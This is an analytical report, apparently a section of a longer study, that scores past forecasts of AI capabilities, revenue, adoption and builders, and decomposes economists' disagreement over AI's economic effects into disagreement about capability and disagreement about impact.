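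An experiment could show which error is usually larger. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* suggests having four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, randomly either multiplying the probabilities of the steps or forecasting as they normally would. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but that is probably far too few. Individual Brier scores in the language model tests had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so two groups of 35 forecasts would typically differ by about 0.04 through chance alone, which is more than the effect of any prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues tried. Reducing that chance difference to 0.005 would take about 2,000 forecasts in each group.

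## What do recent AI forecasts show when scored part by part?

Until someone runs an experiment that large, the best evidence comes from AI forecasts whose dates have passed. Several people have scored whole sets of these forecasts, usually giving each set one total. Almost every forecast in these sets pairs a date with a claim about an ability, a price, a number of users or who the maker will be.

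### Maths medals and cheap hydrogen

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of those 38 concern what AI can do. Three are about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

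| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The log scores for these probabilities average 2.60 for superforecasters and 1.55 for experts, so the experts typically gave the results nearly three times as much probability. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The overall scores therefore don't show that the AI results surprised superforecasters much more than experts.

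The four misses probably share one cause, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. The forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models then improved much faster than most of the forecasters expected.

The superforecasters weren't skeptical of new technology in general. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

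Hydrogen and carbon capture already worked in 2022, so the forecasters were wrong about their cost and diffusion. On AI, they were wrong about how soon something would become possible. These errors don't show that forecasters are generally too pessimistic about feasibility and too optimistic about cost, because the subject changes along with the type of claim. The difference may arise because hydrogen and carbon capture need factories, unlike software. Albright found a similar divide between computing and everything else in Kahn and Wiener's predictions.

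According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the tournament's forecasters estimated how much computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024, 2030 and 2050. These estimates cover developers' spending on training, which can rise sharply while the price of using AI falls.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Extending a trend works for benchmark scores or the price of hydrogen because there are earlier figures, but it can't predict which company will be first.

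### Right about the tests, half right about the money

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, analysed the answers with the organisers. The respondents weren't typical. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

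| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: problems from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
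| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The five benchmark questions are feasibility claims with a deadline. The median forecast was almost exact on two, too low on two and too high on one. Epoch AI calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Measured against the revised result, the OSWorld forecast missed by more than the SWE-bench Verified forecast.

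The large Cybench error arose at least partly because the organisers gave respondents a baseline that was too low. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Some respondents also expected companies to withhold high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what AI could do.

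The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high for any single model, since none had solved 87% of the problems by the end of 2025. It was about right for all models together, because 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI has run on the benchmark.

The largest important miss was on revenue. Among respondents who gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, only 58% were right. The organisers had again supplied an old figure, $4.7 billion, when the companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster had expected the same growth from the correct figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

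Revenue is the closest this survey comes to a diffusion claim, but it is an imperfect measure because a company can double its revenue by doubling either its customers or its prices. The organisers didn't ask a separate question about price, which they would have needed to distinguish the two.

The survey also included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The fourth question, about persuasion, became void when OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

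Respondents got the weapons question wrong because they misjudged what was feasible. Many doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, and they seem to have been right. But OpenAI's criteria could also be met by a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known kind of weapon. The respondents thought that was unlikely too, but that condition was enough to raise the rating.

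### One speed for fifteen predictions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain and includes many numbers that its authors could check against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) score each number by how fast the world moved compared with the scenario, so 100% means as fast and 50% means half as fast. They put the overall speed at about 65% in February 2026, and raised it to about 75% in a note added in July, based on a preliminary analysis.

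The separate results vary much more than the total suggests.

| Part | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark (SWE-bench Verified) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Time horizon (length of coding task that AI can do) | A published curve | 104% or 66% of the predicted speed |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
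| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rising from the start of 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| Lead over rival American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Scores on the coding benchmark rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark, so a shared mistake about one test explains part of the scenario's low score.

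The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI completes 80% of the time. The scenario's forecast of it has two scores because the published graph contained an error and didn't match the scenario's own model. AI progress was slightly ahead of the model's central curve but a third slower than the published curve. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who relied on the published graph in 2025 had the forecast that failed.

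The research speed-up fell behind mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of its starting level. They now think AI sped up research at the end of 2025 about as much as they had first assumed for the start of the scenario. The measurements behind this estimate conflict. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median respondent said that AI doubled their coding speed.

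Company value is investors' combined guess about all five claims, so it can fall behind the scenario while revenue runs ahead. Revenue has since moved well past the scenario. Todd notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company making $38 billion a year in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was making about $65 billion.

The total also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Averaging all 15 gives a speed of 75%, and their median is 84%. If the seven computing predictions averaged 100%, the other eight would have to average about 53% to give a mean of 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo average within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%.

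Lifland and Kokotajlo published both figures but prefer the lower one because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI can do with it. That's a good reason for someone who wants to know when AI will automate research, but an investor in chip factories might reasonably use the higher figure. The choice matters because Lifland and Kokotajlo use the speed to adjust the scenario's dates. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

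Comparing the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events also overstates how wrong its authors were. As Todd points out, the scenario describes the course of events they thought most likely, not their median forecast. It is often easier to think of many small ways progress could be delayed than ways it could speed up, so the most likely date for a milestone can be earlier than the date by which they gave it a 50% chance.

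Some of the scenario's written predictions were about cost and diffusion. It said the best AI agents would cost hundreds of dollars a month, and that assistants that can use a computer would struggle to gain widespread use in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge both predictions broadly right. They admit that a passage about how companies train models was an easy prediction, since it was already true when they published it.

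### Who would make it

Builder claims, which concern who will build advanced AI, are rare in the tournament and the survey but central to *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, that closed American laboratories would pull ahead as long as they guarded their secrets, and that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. He also expected the US government to take over the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028.

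Reviewers who scored the essay two years later agree on much of it. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of its claims about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on the way by May 2026. For example, Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI would soon master GPQA, a graduate-level science test on which the best model he cited scored 60%. By 2026 a Google model had scored 94.3%. He had also predicted that electricity would limit American data centres more than chips would.

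Graders disagree about the clearest miss in Aschenbrenner's essay. Harris (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to check the essay's main claims in March 2026, and Google's Gemini to criticise the results. Revenue was the clearest miss in this evaluation, because Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous figure was $60 billion. After a reader objected that it wasn't yet April and that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't bad, Harris softened the wording.

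By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July, so the prediction was almost exactly right if it was about the leading AI companies combined. If it was about a single company, it was too high, since Anthropic, the largest, was still well short of $100 billion in September.

A commenter on Harris's post who keeps a running scorecard of the essay chose a different miss, the claim that open models would fade. The commenter estimated that Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 and Qwen were only three to six months behind the best closed ones. An earlier comment had argued that Chinese laboratories aren't at the front because they rely on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. That is relevant to whether they could lead without American models to copy, but it doesn't support the claim that open models would fade, because people can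 still download a distilled model.

Evidence since then shows that Aschenbrenner was wrong to claim that no one could follow closely behind the leaders. In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on a leaderboard for web development, although State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) warns that this was a lead on one task, not overall. The Record reported in November 2026 that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap and worked well. The strongest models on sale are still closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Aschenbrenner was right about who would make the best model.

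Dubach thinks this error damages the rest of the essay. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories locked down so that China couldn't steal their work, but Chinese companies caught up mostly by reading published papers and reverse engineering, which tighter security does little to stop. Dubach compares the essay to a series circuit, where one broken component stops the current. The essay makes what this report calls a compound claim, because its political conclusion requires fast progress, decisive military stakes and AI that people can control.

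Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government takeover has until 2028 to come true. By May 2026 no laboratories had merged into a national project, Congress hadn't provided the trillions of dollars he expected, and export controls had loosened. The government has become more involved since then. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. That gave officials some control over who could use the models, but a private company still built them.

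*AI 2027* made a different kind of builder claim. Its authors invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, so nobody can grade them on who leads. They could grade only the size of the lead, which they had overestimated. One reader complained that their grading doesn't name the company with the lead of zero to two months, and doubted that any single company leads, since different companies are ahead at different things.

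### Sixty-nine forecasts, and no price

The yearly predictions in the *State of AI Report* have the longest record of any of these sets. By autumn 2026, the report had graded 69 of its own forecasts, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed (State of AI Report, 2026). That means 48% came true, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones.

An analysis of the *State of AI Report*'s forecasts from 2018 to 2024 gives accuracy by topic, counting partly correct forecasts as half right. Accuracy was 75% for industry, 63% for research, 44% for hardware, and 38% each for geopolitics and investment. Dubach reports a similar pattern in Aschenbrenner's essay, and suggests that forecasters can extend a steady technical trend but can't predict elections or political alliances that way. The *State of AI Report* samples are too small to prove this. For example, the 38% for geopolitics comes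 from only four forecasts, of which one came true, one partly did and two failed.

The topics don't match the five claims, however. A forecast about industry, for example, might concern a company's product or the number of its customers. Sorting the 69 forecasts by claim gives different results.

About a dozen of the forecasts name a company, a country or open-source developers as the maker of something. Seven came true, one partly came true and four failed. The successes include a 2018 forecast that Google's DeepMind would produce an AI that could play the video game StarCraft, and a 2024 forecast that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. The second came true about three months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. The failures include forecasts that Facebook would make a breakthrough in virtual reality and that Apple's research would drive a shift to AI that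 runs on users' own devices.

Seven out of 12 is a respectable score, but some of these forecasts were loosely worded. One said that a laboratory in China would make "a significant research breakthrough", and the forecasters counted contest wins and fast training as enough. Another said in 2021 that Anthropic would become a third centre of AGI research within a year. That didn't happen in time, but Anthropic is now one of the three leading companies. The forecast was therefore right about the company, unlike the Picturephone forecasts, which were right only about the product.

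The forecasts about adoption split neatly by how many users they needed. Those that required a single user or a modest number tended to succeed:

- One Hollywood-grade production would use AI for visual effects.
- One large company outside the biggest technology firms would adopt machine learning that protects privacy.
- AI audio tools would attract more than 100,000 developers.

Those that required a large share or first place tended to fail:

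- A major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents.
- A programming tool called JAX would grow from 1% to 5% of new projects.
- A video game generated by AI as people play would be the most watched on Twitch, a streaming site.

The successful forecasts needed only one adopter, which shows little more than a demonstration does, so they were close to feasibility claims. The failed ones needed many people to change what they did within a year. A forecaster could get a good record on "diffusion" by choosing low adoption thresholds.

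None of the 69 forecasts gives a price for having AI do a piece of work. One was that a company would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which is again the builder's spending. Another mentioned that the cost of running models would grow, but the authors marked it on whether large technology companies were buying chip makers or building their own chips. These eight years of forecasts therefore don't show whether their authors are good at predicting what AI will cost.

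The forecasters say that their misses are a matter of timing "more than direction". That is true of the $1 billion model, which came later than they predicted, and of Anthropic. It's less convincing for JAX or the game on Twitch. They count late arrivals as misses, so this explanation doesn't improve their score.

### Eighteen months of surprises, mostly in maths

Todd reviewed forecasts from the 18 months before October 2026, including his own, and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. He had joined the LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, but he expected the best score on FrontierMath to be only 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

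The AI Digest respondents, whom Epoch AI describes as mostly junior and expecting AGI soon, had forecast 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd, writing more than half a year later, gave a lower figure for a later date. His newer information didn't help because he doubted that the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one.

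He also blames a mistake in arithmetic. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, because the score doubles at a roughly steady rate. Someone who expects a gain of two points each time will see little progress early on and be surprised by the larger gains later.

Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He now reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

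In January 2026 the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions for the year, and in August she checked them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five areas, she had named an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by December, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in maths, somewhat ahead at playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule at making videos and organising events.

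She knew of no AI that had planned a wedding for 100 guests, and she thought she would have heard of one. She found a child's birthday party harder to judge. AI might already be able to plan one if somebody took enough trouble, but few people want to put that much effort or money into a party. Without a public demonstration, she couldn't tell whether AI lacked the ability or people just hadn't used it.

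She estimates that AI reached her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She also warns that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which are easier for AI as well. This problem affects every set of graded forecasts. People can mark a maths contest, so forecasts about maths get graded, and maths is also where AI improved most. Predictions about judgement or trustworthiness rarely have an agreed test, so they don't appear in the totals.

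Forecasts of revenue and AI use were also too low, but by smaller margins. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd says they had already passed that figure five months before then. Most panel members expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or jobs so far.

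By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions*, which gathers striking public predictions, finds that most of those about 2025 overestimated AI's abilities. It explains that people who make notable predictions about next year are likely to be the ones who expect AI to be impressive. A panel avoids much of this bias because its organisers put the same questions to everyone, including people who would never have published a prediction. The claim that forecasters underestimate AI therefore holds for panels that answered numerical questions, but not for the bold predictions that become news.

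### When forecasters mark their own work

Todd, Cotra, *AI 2027* and the *State of AI Report* graded their own forecasts, which make up four of these sets. All four published their misses, and Todd and Cotra both concluded that they had been too cautious about AI's progress. Admitting this is easy for people who already believe that AI is advancing quickly, since it supports their main view.

The *State of AI Report* publishes a reason for every mark, so readers can check how strictly it scores its own predictions. In 2021 it predicted that a smaller image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% at a tenth of the size. It marked this as correct after a model scored 89.53% at about a fifth of the size, which missed both conditions. It also marked as correct a prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major American or Spotify chart, and part of its evidence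 was a song that reached number 27 in Germany.

In a third case, the authors had predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI. A year later they widened this to "acquires or builds" and marked it correct, although their stated rule is never to edit a prediction after publication. Without these three successes, their success rate would fall from 48% to 43%.

Outsiders have also found the forecasters too harsh on themselves. They gave themselves five successes for their ten forecasts from 2024. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* calls this tough but fair, and quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought they could have claimed seven or eight. Lenient and strict scoring don't reliably cancel out, so the true figure is probably several points higher or lower.

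Some claims leave more to the grader's judgment than others. Anyone can look up a benchmark score or a company's revenue and check the grade, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated both the predicted and the actual speed-up of AI research themselves. Builder claims fall in between, since nobody disputes who made a model but people can disagree about whether it leads.

Outside graders don't remove the problem either. Harris used an AI model to grade predictions about AI, and Cotra left much of the grading to two models that sometimes gave different grades. Cotra first announced that her prediction about a paper in a leading mathematics journal had come true early. Readers then pointed out that AI had found the proofs but might not write them up well enough to publish. Her prediction combined two feasibility claims, one about proving and one about explaining, and only the first was clearly true.

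### What holds across the sets

The most consistent result is that panels and surveys underestimated AI companies' revenue. Forecasts from the AI Digest survey, LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027* had all proved too low by 2026 or earlier. But this agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because it concerns one trend in a few companies, which most of the forecasters were watching at the same time.

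Forecasters also underestimated AI's test scores more often than they overestimated them. SWE-bench Verified is a clear exception, where both *AI 2027* and the survey predicted scores that were too high. Nobody has a good record on wider diffusion, because few forecasts predicted adoption by a large share of users, and most of those were wrong.

There's too little evidence to say how well anyone predicts cost. The only clear AI price forecast in these sets is in *AI 2027*, which predicted agents costing hundreds of dollars a month. Forecasts of prices outside AI did worse in the 2022 tournament. Claims about who will build advanced AI are nearly as scarce, and some graders check the maker's name while others check the size of its lead or whether rivals survive.

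| Forecasts | Feasibility by a date | Cost | Diffusion | Builder | Who marked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Too low on all four AI results | Green hydrogen too cheap; for AI, only the developer's spending | Carbon capture far too high | None reported | Organisers |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Two right, two too low, one too high | Not asked | Revenue about half the actual figure | Not asked | Epoch AI with the organisers |
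| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Coding benchmark too high; task length on pace or too high | Right that the best agents would be expensive | Revenue about right, then too low in 2026 | Lead too long; no company named | Its authors |
| *Situational Awareness* | Mostly right; AGI by 2027 still open | Only the builders' spending | Revenue right or too high, depending on the reading | Wrong that open models would fade; state takeover still open | Outsiders, one of them using AI |
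| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | Mixed | None | Right for small numbers of users, mostly wrong for large shares | 7 of about 12 right | Its authors |
| Todd's own forecasts, 2025 | Far too low on maths and coding | None | Use at work slightly low; revenue perhaps too high | None | Himself |

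## Do experts disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about what follows from it?

Graders could score those forecasts because their dates had passed. Forecasts of what AI will do to the economy mostly run to 2030 or 2050, so nobody can score them yet. But splitting them is already useful because it can show where people disagree. Two economists who expect very different growth may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or they may expect the same abilities and disagree about their effects. Better tests of AI would help settle a dispute about its abilities, but not one about its effects.

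### The same AI for everyone

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey to separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about what follows from it. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. These counts exclude experts who didn't meet the study's criteria. The survey took eight hours on average.

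Respondents first gave the probability that each of three descriptions would best match AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
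- **Rapid:** AI beats people at most mental and physical tasks. It can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was adopted, and that an ability counted only if AI could do the thing as cheaply and reliably as a person. Each scenario therefore combines feasibility, timing and cost, and leaves out diffusion. Someone who expected very capable but very expensive AI in 2030 would have had to choose a slower scenario.

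Respondents then forecast the American economy both overall and assuming each scenario. The table shows their median forecasts of average yearly growth for 2025–2029. The probabilities are averages, and the AI experts' figure comes from a summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth overall | Growth if slow | Growth if moderate | Growth if rapid |
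|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |

The economists' answers are consistent. They gave the three scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Weighting their forecast for each scenario by its probability gives 0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3%, or about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast.

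Even rapid progress didn't lead them to expect explosive economic growth. For the late 2040s, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. American growth averaged about 4% between 1951 and 1973. When economists explained why such capable AI would add so little, they most often made a claim about diffusion, writing that adoption would be slow and uneven, as it had been with electricity, cars and personal computers.

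### Where the disagreement lies

Medians don't show how much individual forecasters differ. Karger and colleagues measured this with variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a set of forecasts can be divided into parts that add up to the total.

The researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's low, middle and high growth forecasts, then pooled the curves. Respondents gave this range only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and worked out its curve from the overall and rapid curves. The variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from four sources.

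| Source of variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given the scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given the scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists disagree more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about how capable AI will be. Disagreement about effects alone would typically put an economist's growth forecast about 0.6 percentage points from the average, while disagreement about capability alone would put it less than 0.1 points away. Disagreement about effects accounts for more than 50 times as much of the variance in forecasts, but variance squares these distances, which makes the gap look larger. Most of the variance comes from each economist's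 own uncertainty, not from disagreement between them.

The pattern holds for every group and outcome that the study analysed this way. It is strongest in the AI experts' forecasts of how many Americans will be working or looking for work in 2050. Disagreement about effects accounts for 61.7% of the variance in those forecasts, more than the experts' own uncertainty does, and disagreement about capability accounts for 0.7%.

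The method could have given the opposite answer, as Karger and colleagues show with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Their overall forecasts are 4.4% and 2.8%, mostly because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. That disagreement makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects makes up 3%.

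The difference between the example and the real economists comes from how the capability part works. It equals

(variance of the forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress) × (growth if rapid − growth if not)².

The imaginary forecasters expect rapid progress to add about five percentage points to growth, while the real economists expect it to add about one. The economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is. A quarter of them gave it a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds one point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises a growth forecast by only about 0.13 points.

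If all the economists had believed that rapid progress would bring growth of 18% a year, the same change would have moved the forecast by about two points. The capability part would have been roughly 250 times as large, exceeding the disagreement about effects. The 0.3% therefore means that economists' views on AI barely affect their growth forecasts, not that they agree about AI.

### "About the AI, not about the economics"

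The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collected 14 published forecasts of how much AI would add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, the forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about its present effects, the speed of adoption or how easily AI can substitute for people.

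The lowest forecast depends heavily on the AI capabilities assumed in it. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years. He used estimates that AI could help with 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that automating 23% of those would be profitable within a decade. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks, and he assumed that AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each. The 23% is a cost claim, while the 20% is a feasibility claim about AI as it was in 2023.

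At the other end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's forecast of about 18% growth a year assumes that machines can do every task within 20 years. They also forecast a fall in wages of about 85%. The 30% growth figure comes from a model that Ege Erdil built with colleagues at Epoch AI. Erdil accepts much of the model's economics, but he doesn't expect growth like that in the next ten years, partly because he thinks it will take longer to arrive than the model predicts.

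In another essay, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) writes that most academic forecasts assume no growth in AI's abilities. If so, many of these economists were estimating the effects of the AI of the time and publishing the result as a forecast, not predicting that AI would stall. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* likewise begins its explanation of the disagreement between Acemoglu and Korinek with the question of which work AI can do.

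Acemoglu's later comments also fit Cunningham's view. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he had signed a statement by economists urging action on AI, and that recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption. But his worry was about disruption, which is compatible with modest growth.

Better AI would not close the whole gap, however. If AI could do every task and using it were always profitable, Acemoglu's 0.71% would grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.046, to about 15% over ten years. That is 1.4% a year, still far below 18%. In his formula, which suits small improvements, AI cuts costs. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines replace workers, so the supply of workers no longer limits how much the economy can produce. Someone who assumes full automation still has to choose between these economic models.

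### Can both be right?

Cunningham compared forecasters who made different assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same three descriptions of AI, and found that economists who accepted the most extreme one still expected growth of around 3%. Both results can be right, because much of the gap between forecasts of 0.07 and 30 points comes from different assumptions about AI, while economists given the same description mostly disagree about its effects.

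The study may understate the importance of disagreement about capability for several reasons. Karger and colleagues point out one of them, which is that each scenario combines mental abilities, such as research and programming, with physical ones, such as robotics. Two economists could both imagine rapid progress while one pictures robots in every factory and the other pictures capable software but clumsy robots. If they then forecast different growth, the study would count this as disagreement about AI's effects, even though they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

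Some forecasters departed from the scenario descriptions, but the researchers think this made little difference, because most of them did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. That is a reason to trust the reported size of the disagreement, but it also suggests that some growth forecasts for the "rapid" scenario were really for a world with weaker robots than the scenario described.

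Dates cause a second problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first set of growth forecasts covers 2025–2029, so even the most capable AI might arrive too late to affect growth in those years. With the 2050 forecasts, two people who agree about AI in 2030 can still disagree about how much it will improve over the next 20 years, and the study would again count that as disagreement about effects.

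The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year in the pooled forecasts, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. One superforecaster who took part reports on the blog Bayesian Investor that they gave rapid progress a 49% chance, the highest of any superforecaster, and forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. Very few other respondents were at the extreme on both capability and effects, so the study provides little evidence about people who expect AI to transform the economy.

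A second sample supports the researchers' main finding. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% in the original sample, but forecast the same 2.5% overall growth for 2030. The two samples consisted of different economists answering at different times, so this isn't a clean experiment.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raises a separate objection to how LEAP asked about the scenarios that year. LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that 40 out of 100 panellists will choose "rapid" and 60 "moderate" would answer 40% for "rapid", even though they are sure that it won't be the most popular choice. To find where experts disagree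 about AI, a survey needs to ask what they believe about AI itself.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Karger and colleagues relied on respondents to keep adoption out of their answers about ability, but people may not be able to do this. Grace and colleagues told the AI researchers in their 2023 survey to ignore adoption, yet the group asked about every occupation gave a 50% date 69 years later than the group asked about every task (see the first section).

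The gap appeared in each of the survey's first three editions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which 352 researchers answered in 2016.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

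If the answers about occupations partly reflected adoption, respondents were expecting people to take several decades to start using machines that could already do their jobs. The average adoption lag in Comin and Hobijn's data is 45 years, which makes this plausible, though it is well short of 69 years. Expecting slow adoption would be a reasonable view about diffusion, and close to the one Karger's economists gave in writing.

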